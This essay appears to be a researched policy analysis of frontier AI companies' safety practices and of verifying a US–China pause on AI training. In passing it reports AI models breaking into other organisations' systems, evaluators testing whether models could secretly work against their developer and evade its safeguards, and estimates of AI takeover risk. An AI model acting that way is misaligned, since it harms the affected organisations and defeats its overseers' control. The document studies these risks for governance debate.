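If rivals would otherwise run a 20% risk, a company with a one-in-ten chance of winning and no imitators would have to halve that risk in its own system, a 10-point advantage, to break even. If rivals copied half of its advantage, 1.8 points would be enough. Copying can also determine whether a company raises or lowers the total risk. In the earlier example, a company with a 25% chance of winning, a 6-point advantage and an r of 2 points raised the total risk by half a point. If its rivals copied a fifth of its advantage,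 it would lower the total risk by 0.4 points instead.

Only copying that would not have happened without the company counts towards f. Nobody has measured f or r, so people have to judge them from the companies' record.

### Safety research on the newest models

A frontier developer can study the most capable models before anyone else has them, and other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Carlsmith's job at Anthropic is partly research of this kind. He helps write Claude's model spec, or constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave.

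Carlsmith raises an objection to his own project. Most of the danger from misalignment may come from systems that disobey their spec, in which case a better spec does little good. It is easy to write a rule against taking over the world and much harder to build a system that follows it. He gives this some weight, but replies that a system could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions exactly, as in the story of King Midas. The spec also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also wants to see how his own rather abstract ideas about alignment hold up in practice.

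People can do some of this research without working at a frontier developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with Redwood Research, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now examining similar incidents at Anthropic. As outsiders get better access, research becomes a weaker reason to add another frontier company. But outsiders still need the companies' permission, and only a company that has a frontier model can give them access to one.

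### How the race to the top works

Anthropic calls its attempt to get rivals to copy safer practices the "race to the top". Amodei uses the phrase to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff, customers and reputation to spread them. He rejects the interpretation the name suggests, a race to build safe AI before somebody builds unsafe AI.

He gives recruitment as his main example. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many chose it because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each one who accepts to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He thinks such effects are underestimated because they are decentralised and often implicit.

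Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but thinks it could mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite X whether or not it influenced their decision, and rivals may then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. That mistake would usually be useful, but the effect would last only as long as rivals kept making it.

Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it does so only sometimes. He thinks Anthropic's presence at the front draws other companies into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practices.

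In a footnote, Amodei adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case for being first. Take an invented example of a company with a 2-point safety advantage. At the front, it might have a 25% chance of winning, see rivals copy half of its advantage, and add 1 point of risk through competition, which lowers the total risk by 0.25 points. Slightly behind, it might have a 15% chance of winning, see rivals copy 40%, and add only half a point, which lowers the total risk by 0.48 points, nearly twice as much. A company far enough behind might lose its influence altogether. But a company that takes the race to the top seriously needs to estimate how much influence it would lose by letting a competitor go first.

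### Safety frameworks since 2023

The most visible practice to spread is the safety framework, a published policy on how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by August 2024, and METR (2025) found nine more companies with frameworks by March 2025.

The order fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. METR proposed the idea in 2023, before any company adopted it. Governments then pressed for it, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after that promise. Anthropic had shown that a leading company could operate under such a policy, which may have made the promise easier to obtain, but nobody knows how many of the others would have signed without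 its example.

A company can also copy another's safety framework without becoming much safer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score only 54%, about three times the median.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in February. Some of the companies' promises now depend on what competitors do.

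Some press coverage has made the retreat look wider than that. A picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims, without a source, that nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks but did not report that any of the nine companies had moved them. The wording resembles that of the index, whose reviewers used the phrase "moving goalpost" for the weakened pause promises of four companies. The caption probably combines these two findings, so the evidence supports a retreat by four companies, not nine.

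METR had found conditions for halting development in eight companies' frameworks. Within about seven months of that count, four of the eight had weakened those conditions, including the three companies that the institute rates highest.

The institute's grades don't show much of a race to the top either. Of the eight companies it also graded the previous winter, Meta improved, three kept the same grade and four got a lower one. Two new measures, on safety incidents and military use, may account for some of the decline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Friendlier reviewers might have given higher grades, but they would have found the same changes to the companies' promises.

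Competitors can also lead a company to weaken its safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let a company reduce its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that one more model adds little risk when the danger already exists. With such a provision in several frameworks, the least careful company can lower the standard for the rest.

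### Embedded evaluators

The clearest case of one company copying another began on 12 September 2026. Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Altman accepted the idea the same day and said OpenAI would adopt it. At the end of the month, the heads of several leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to use independent external auditors.

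On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will see unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They may publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may say so.

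In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of all four choices and is glad the work is happening at all, but he insists that this isn't the employee-like access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz fears the company is backing away from that stronger promise.

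Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Anthropic says that the standards for funding and access are still unsettled and that it is discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money. OpenAI copied the idea of embedded evaluators but gave less access than it had promised, though its evaluators look more independent than Anthropic's.

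Altman's promise was plainly a response to Anthropic, since it came before the accord, but the agreements had other causes too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as under pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and California sued the company over its safety record during the week the article covers. OpenAI may have got the idea from Anthropic and acted on it in large part because of the incidents and the lawsuit.

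Other developers have proposed safety measures too. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body that would test frontier models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) summarises a CNN report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body by September. If good practices can start at any of the large companies, the absence of one careful company would matter less than Anthropic's account suggests.

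### Evidence that governments can use

Carlsmith thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to share credible evidence of danger. A government may dismiss an outsider's warning as speculation, but it would struggle to dismiss the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their own models got into other organisations' systems. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the companies, says their risk reports often reveal embarrassing or very alarming things.

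A voluntary practice can also become law, and then it no longer depends on the company that started it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Lawmakers could copy a format that several companies already used, which is perhaps the best evidence that an early example had a lasting effect.

The companies still write the frameworks that the law requires them to follow. Anthropic wrote one document to comply with the law and kept its own policy alongside it. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that even a willing company will treat the legal version as a formality. He doubts that a law could stop a less willing company, such as xAI or Meta, from producing a risk report that meets the requirements but reveals little. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. In November he called for legislation requiring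 embedded evaluators, audits and risk assessments.

### A voice inside the company

Employees can press a company to be more careful, and some have done so together. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees addressed their request to the American government and asked nothing of their employers.

The signatories are prominent, but they want different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. The statement shows that worried employees can speak publicly and keep their jobs, but it doesn't show that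 they can change what their companies build.

Campaigners for a pause often say that people who want to restrain the AI companies should work outside them, because the companies have strong reasons to resist restraint. Carlsmith answers that companies are well placed to take some of the most useful steps towards restraint, such as demonstrating good ways to test for danger and supporting sensible regulation. He also thinks somebody has to use any time gained by a slowdown to learn how to make the technology safe, and he doesn't want to rely entirely on a pause long enough to make that work unnecessary.

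Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he negotiated the freedom to publish on everything else. If that freedom turned out not to be real, he would see it as a strong reason to leave. He plans to manage his finances so that he can resign comfortably, but he worries that colleagues and money could still change his views. He has no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety, and he admits that he is making the problem slightly worse.

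Christiano chose a position with more formal power. As a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, he helps oversee the company that builds the models without being its employee. According to the foundation, it appoints and can replace all the company's directors, though Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. He also sits on the foundation's safety and security committee. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own thresholds.

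In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. Without waiting for a treaty, developers could improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence about risk, and this might also make a treaty easier to reach. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

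Some readers of the statement were dismayed. One had resigned over the news from Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. This reader thought the main lesson of the past decade was how thoroughly the AI companies had captured the safety movement, and expected the appointment to stop Christiano from speaking honestly about the companies. Others pointed out that when he left OpenAI in 2021, he had signed its standard non-disparagement agreement, and that he had never said so publicly. Christiano explained how that had happened and said he held no OpenAI shares. One reader who had shared the concern found his explanation reasonable.

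Another reader defended a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while others stay independent. So far Christiano has not had to give up his entirely. Two months after joining, he could still give his coin-flip warning in Toronto.

It is harder to judge whether the committee can restrain OpenAI. One commenter noted that a company can ignore its own governance. Another argued that most of the danger comes from training a system and using it internally, so halting a release might come too late. The index's reviewers similarly criticized OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group because the company's leaders can override its advice. Christiano's seat gives him information and some authority, but nobody will know how effective that authority is until the committee tries to stop something the company badly wants to do.

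Investors are the other obstacle. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* summarises an argument that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety promises that reduce returns. If that is right, even a company with sincere founders has to maximise profit to stay at the frontier, and employees who joined because of its principles will gradually lose influence.

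### Whether the best practices are good enough

Mowshowitz's main objection to the race to the top is that Anthropic's "top" is still badly inadequate. If the best available practices barely reduce the danger, b − a is small, and even if every other developer copied them, that would not make up for a faster race.

Carlsmith agrees with much of this, even though he took the job. He believes that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and describes the best plan he knows as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will help to cause human extinction, but he feels worse about the present world when he imagines it without Anthropic. Practices that cut the risk from 20% to 18% would be nowhere near good enough, but they would still be worth having if the added competition raised the risk by less than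 2 points. Carlsmith and Mowshowitz could therefore agree that Anthropic's practices are inadequate and disagree only about whether they reduce the risk by more than the added competition increases it.

A company that makes this comparison for itself is likely to judge itself too favorably. Suppose that four companies are equally likely to build the decisive system, that each adds 1 percentage point to the total risk through competition, and that the risks from their systems are 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%. If one left, the other three would share its chance of winning equally. Leaving copying aside, the safest company lowers the total risk by 1 point. The second safest raises it by about a third of a point, even though its system is safer than the average of its rivals' systems. The other two raise it by 1.7 and 3 points. All four companies could sincerely believe they are the safest, but at least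 three would be wrong.

The best reply is to let outsiders judge developers. Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and every other AI developer by behaviour and results it can verify. Embedded evaluators could eventually make that possible. For now, the institute's index offers a rough comparison. It supports Anthropic's belief that it is the most careful of the nine companies graded, giving it a C+ overall and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. On existential safety, the category most relevant to catastrophe, all three received a D or D+.

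## Whether a coordinated global pause is feasible

If even the most careful developers are this unprepared, one response is for all of them to stop together until somebody can do better.

When Hassabis said "I think so" in January, he was talking about a pause of this kind, meant to let regulation and society catch up. In the rest of his answer, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces from Robert Wright's newsletter, he said he had always dreamt that developers would "maybe collaborate, you know, in a scientific way" as the decisive moment came close. According to Semafor, the standards body he proposed in July would receive companies' new models 30 days before launch, and if it found major risks, the frontier developers could slow down together.

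Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. People who want a pause largely agree that it is infeasible under present politics. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty, but they believe that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act. If that is correct, a pause looks infeasible partly because people whom leaders listen to, including Amodei, do not ask for one.

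### What the draft treaty would limit

The draft begins with the United States and China because neither could delay AI development for long by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. So the two would form an executive council, each with a veto, and draw in other states with security guarantees and access to computing, or with sanctions if necessary. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. The draft would include Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, through a separate arrangement like the one that lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities even though it has not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

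The main limit is on the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing one. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to hand over their code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Some developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

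Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the treaty would exempt products such as medical software and self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead.

Amodei is unwilling to accept the last of these. The third step of the plan in his September essay is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". But he wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and he would keep the export controls that stop China from buying the best chips. China would have to accept a deal that kept it behind. The MIRI draft offers China equality, which makes it easier for China to sign but harder for the United States.

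### How small a data centre inspectors could find

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would look for undeclared clusters using sales records, electricity use, satellite images and informers.

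The next table shows the drafters' opinions about what governments could find, along with how long a hidden cluster would need to do a forbidden amount of training, given the drafters' assumptions about chip speed. The last column is for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which an American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report.

| Hidden H100s | Could governments find them? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
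|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The treaty allows them | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Perhaps only with great difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would exceed the treaty's main limit in under two weeks, and the drafters are not sure anyone could find one that small. They deliberately set the limit low, though, so a breach is less alarming than it sounds. To train a model a hundred times larger, a violator would have to keep the same cluster secret for three years or build a bigger one that intelligence agencies would probably notice. The treaty could therefore catch an attempt to overtake the 2025 frontier through scale alone much more reliably than it could enforce the limit itself.

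This margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, and a cluster of 1,000 hidden chips would be very dangerous. They therefore also want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

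Research is much harder to police than data centres. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes enough chips to attract attention.

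Scher lists 28 ways to check on researchers, including rewards for informers, interviews, sting operations and AI systems that read a company's code. Some have long precedents, such as the resident inspectors that the American nuclear regulator has kept at every power plant since 1978. Scher himself doubts others, such as lie detectors. He guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, what now takes a year would take between 10 and 100 years.

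That guess assumes that the researchers are people, of whom perhaps tens of thousands matter. AI systems already do a growing share of the work, and anyone can copy them. A small enough research model might run on home computers. Governments could monitor such systems more intrusively than they could monitor scientists, but would first have to find the systems. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a research ban that is workable now may become unworkable.

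### What inspectors could learn inside a data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing, without stealing the owner's models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways of checking:

1. Security features inside the chips that record what they do.
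2. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips.
3. Outside sensors, such as power meters.
4. Protection and rewards for whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Ordinary spying.

States could start using the last three fairly soon, though their success depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal those people are. The other three would provide more information, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers have done much more research.

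Later work supports their caution. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power meter by itself limits hidden computing only weakly. Every calculation uses energy, and the owner cannot tamper with a meter outside the machine, but the owner controls the data, the number format and the chip's settings, which all affect how much energy each calculation uses. A machine doing a few energy-intensive calculations can therefore draw the same power as one doing many that use little energy each. A meter limits hidden computing much more if inspectors can also, for example, re-run the declared work and measure the energy it takes.

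*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes another design, which puts taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps store a short mathematical fingerprint of the data instead of the data itself. An auditor can later demand the original data, check it against the fingerprint, and have a secure facility examine it. A cheater might still train a forbidden model but could not get it out of the building unnoticed. The design does not require a processor that both sides trust, and the researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

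Hardware good enough for a treaty would take longer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant counters inside the chips, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, a total of five and a half to eight years. In the meantime, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, which would make the chips harder to track. Scher and colleagues hope that adding devices to existing chips could take only a year or two if governments already know where the chips are. Until then, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access, or on switching the chips off.

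A pause that began in 2027 would depend mainly on inspectors, informers and spies. They may be enough to stop anyone from using thousands of chips to train a new model for months, but they would probably not satisfy a government that expects its rival to cheat skilfully.

### What would happen to a violator

Under the draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain. The penalties start with trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If those fail, or if there is no time for them, any member may sabotage the violator's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members promise not to treat this as aggression. Members may do the same to states that never signed. No member may annex territory or overthrow a government. The cited precedents are the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli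 and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

In those precedents, powerful states attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. An air strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a nuclear war, so neither superpower could easily threaten the other with such a strike. Both members must also agree to the council's decisions, so either could apparently block a formal finding against itself. If one cheated, the other's most believable response would be to start building again.

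### Two views of the game

People who disagree about feasibility often disagree about what each side wants. Suppose that two countries must each decide whether to pause or build, and that each values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | The rival pauses | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 in one view, 5 in the other | 2 |

Let t be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4t on average. If building while the rival pauses is worth 3, building is worth 3t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + t, on average. Pausing is better when 4t > 2 + t, or when t is more than two thirds. In this game, neither country wants to cheat on a mutual pause or to pause alone. If building while the rival pauses is worth 5, building is worth 2 + 3t on average. That is more than 4t for any t, so this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries build and get 2 each instead of the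 4 each they would get if both paused.

Scher and colleagues evidently think the game with the 3 describes the race to superintelligence. They call the race "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat illusory, because a country that wins dies along with everyone else. The other view is common in Washington. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins, and will use it for strategic gain. Anthropic has similarly argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. It may be worried less about winning the 5 than about falling behind and getting the 0.

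A government's estimate of the danger helps determine whether it expects to gain by breaking a joint pause. Suppose that a joint pause is worth 4, and that having the only superintelligence is worth 6 if it goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. A government that puts the risk of its own project at one in six values building alone at 5, so it would gain by breaking the pause. If it puts the risk at one half, building alone is worth only 3, and it does better by keeping to the pause. The two options are worth the same at a risk of one third. Persuading leaders that AI is dangerous would therefore make them want a treaty and also give them less reason to break it.

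In the game where building while the other side pauses is worth 3, each side's expectations of the other can decide the outcome, even if the danger and the payoffs stay the same. If each thinks the other has a 50% chance of pausing, building is worth 2.5 and pausing 2, so both build and conclude that they were right to be suspicious. If each puts the chance at 75%, pausing is worth 3 and building 2.75, so both pause. Telling a government that the other side will never stop may therefore help make it true, as with rival companies.

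The American and Chinese governments may already have treated each other's AI ambitions as a reason to pursue their own. Baker and colleagues cite reports that lobbyists turned Congress away from regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would cause America to lose its lead to China. They also cite accounts of the Chinese government retreating from stricter proposals during a debate in which some argued that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

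Optimism doesn't help in the game with the 5, however, because a country that trusts its rival loses. Trust is also harder with more players. If four other countries or companies must all hold back, and each decides independently, a player in the game with the 3 has to be about 90% sure that each one will pause before the chance that all four do passes two thirds.

### How inspections change the game

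Inspections can turn the game with the 5 into the game with the 3. Let d be the chance that the honest side catches a cheat in time, meaning early enough to start building again and leave both sides with 2. Cheating on a country that pauses then pays 5 − 3d on average instead of 5, and pausing while the other side cheats pays 2d instead of 0. Pausing is the better choice when

t > (2 − 2d)/(1 + d)

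| Chance of catching a cheat in time (d) | Value of cheating on a pauser | Value of pausing against a cheat | Trust needed (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | Impossible |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 67% | 3 | 1.3 | 40% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 11% |

Without inspections, pausing makes no sense, however much a government trusts its rival. If inspectors catch cheating two times out of three, the payoff from cheating drops to 3, and pausing makes sense if a government thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to comply. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in the newsletter amodo, describes this effect when it says that verification would let both countries slow down without naive trust.

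Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose that each of Baker and colleagues' six methods has a 20% chance of exposing a secret project in time, and that the methods fail independently. The three that rely on people would together catch about half of secret projects, and a government would have to be 69% sure that its rival would comply. All six would catch about three quarters, and the government would need to be only 30% sure. If the missing engineering gets done, a treaty that only friendly countries could sign now might also work between rivals.

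Inspections help less if they raise false alarms. If d is two thirds but there is also a one-in-four chance that a mistaken accusation ends an honest pause, a joint pause is worth 3.5 instead of 4, and the trust needed rises from 40% to 57%. A power meter with a wide margin of error could lead to false accusations if inspectors read it strictly, or to missed violations if they read it leniently.

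Believing that a treaty is impossible can also make it so. A government that believes this has no reason to pay for the devices that would make a treaty possible. If a frightening accident then changed leaders' minds, the devices would not be ready. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 brought fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals, but eight years of chip development cannot be done overnight.

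### What governments did in 2026

The July letter from AI companies' employees asked for what the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes as the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In the game's terms, the signatories asked Washington to raise d before anyone has to choose. This request is narrower than a pause, so a signatory could think a pause impossible at present, or undesirable, and still sign.

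On 22 September, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports. The next day, Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments to agree on global safety rules. The companies were asking for more coordination than the American president would accept, which weakens the idea that their lack of interest is the only obstacle to a coordinated pause.

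Later that week, however, Trump hosted President Xi, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue. Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported, while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Amodei applauded the channel in his November essay. Neither measure limits training runs, but arms control often begins with such steps, and the MIRI draft includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

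American policy groups hoped for more from the talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two sides to discuss slowing down and to define their most urgent safety concerns. IFP wants them to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. Beijing's willingness to talk shows that it sees some use in discussing the subject, but not that it would accept a limit, least of all one that left the American lead in place.

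The strongest proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. Companies would need a federal charter, and regulators would have full access to their systems, staff and buildings. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that a court could also force an offending company to dissolve. Sanders's office noted that AI companies have said they would stop if their technology became too hard to control, and complained that none had done anything meaningful to back this up.

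The bill would make the United States stop first and then negotiate. It instructs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, negotiators would have about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Someone who believes in the game with the 5 would say this gives China an advantage, while someone who believes in the other game might hope that an American halt would raise China's confidence above two thirds. The bill would at least give American inspectors the powers that a treaty needs.

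The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Two less drastic bills have sponsors from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

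The law that Amodei called for in November would also set speed limits, to stop AI systems from building their successors without people. This is in some tension with his claim that a pause is infeasible. Inspectors enforcing a global speed limit would have to find the same chips and watch the same researchers as they would for a pause, and they might find it harder to tell whether a company was going too fast than whether it was training at all. If the world could verify a speed limit, it could probably verify a pause. The remaining difference is how much governments would have to give up, and Amodei has good reason to think that they would accept a slowdown more readily than a halt.

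### One arms-control success and one failure

The START I treaty of 1991 shows that bitter rivals can monitor each other's weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. They told each other where their missiles were, kept them away from space-launch sites to avoid confusion, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

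Missiles are large, and only two countries had to agree about them. Each side also kept enough weapons to destroy the other, so a few hidden missiles would hardly have mattered. Large data centres resemble missiles in some ways, and the two leading AI powers could exchange locations and inspectors as the Cold War rivals did. But each would fear that a single hidden project could be decisive. The treaty also took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, while Christiano thinks AI developed at full speed has an even chance of taking over within three years.

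The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept many countries from building nuclear weapons, but it failed with North Korea. Other states' spies gave the International Atomic Energy Agency evidence that North Korea was producing undeclared plutonium, and the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea later left the treaty and built the bomb. In the game's terms, d was high enough, but nobody was willing or able to act on the evidence. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and built their own weapons.

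The world has lived with those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it could not live with even one in the case of superintelligence, which they compare to a full-scale nuclear war. They are therefore asking for a treaty that works better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though AI spreads partly as ideas and computer files. Such a treaty is more feasible because a country that wanted to overtake the most advanced AI systems today would need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. North Korea could not easily do this in secret, though China or the United States might.

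The two superpowers could probably verify a pause on very large training runs within a year or two, if they both wanted one. A ban on research, or a halt lasting decades, looks much more doubtful. The political obstacle is currently larger than the technical one, though it could disappear faster.

### Whether this belief predicts strategy

Scher and colleagues write that nobody is going to implement their agreement "tomorrow". Meindertsma seems more hopeful, since his account of his p(doom) implies at least a 30% chance that the world pauses. If Amodei means a chance of a few per cent when he says "infeasible", he and Meindertsma disagree much more about the chance of a pause than about p(doom).

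| Person or group | View of a coordinated pause | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Infeasible and undesirable | Builds; asks for pacing |
| Hassabis | Would probably support one if everyone joined | Builds; asks for a standards body |
| Coxon | Doubts that the world is on course to prevent a global race | Left Anthropic; wants a coordinated slowdown |
| Scher and colleagues | No political will yet; leaders could find it | Draft a treaty to have it ready |
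| Irving | Fewer than ten people could agree to slow down | Works outside the companies; wants a slowdown now |
| Meindertsma | At least 30% likely, by implication | Campaigns for one |

Like Amodei, Scher's group and Coxon doubt that a pause is coming, but they want one anyway, so estimates of the current odds do not separate these people well. They differ from Amodei more clearly over whether pressure from influential people would raise the odds. Irving, Meindertsma and Scher's group think it would. This fits the earlier example of the builder and the campaigner. At least among people who lead organisations, beliefs about how far such pressure could raise the odds probably predict strategy better than p(doom) does.

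It predicts much less about the staff of AI companies. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome on the present course. He endorsed the Sanders bill, as did Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Both publicly support a halt while working for companies that the bill would stop.

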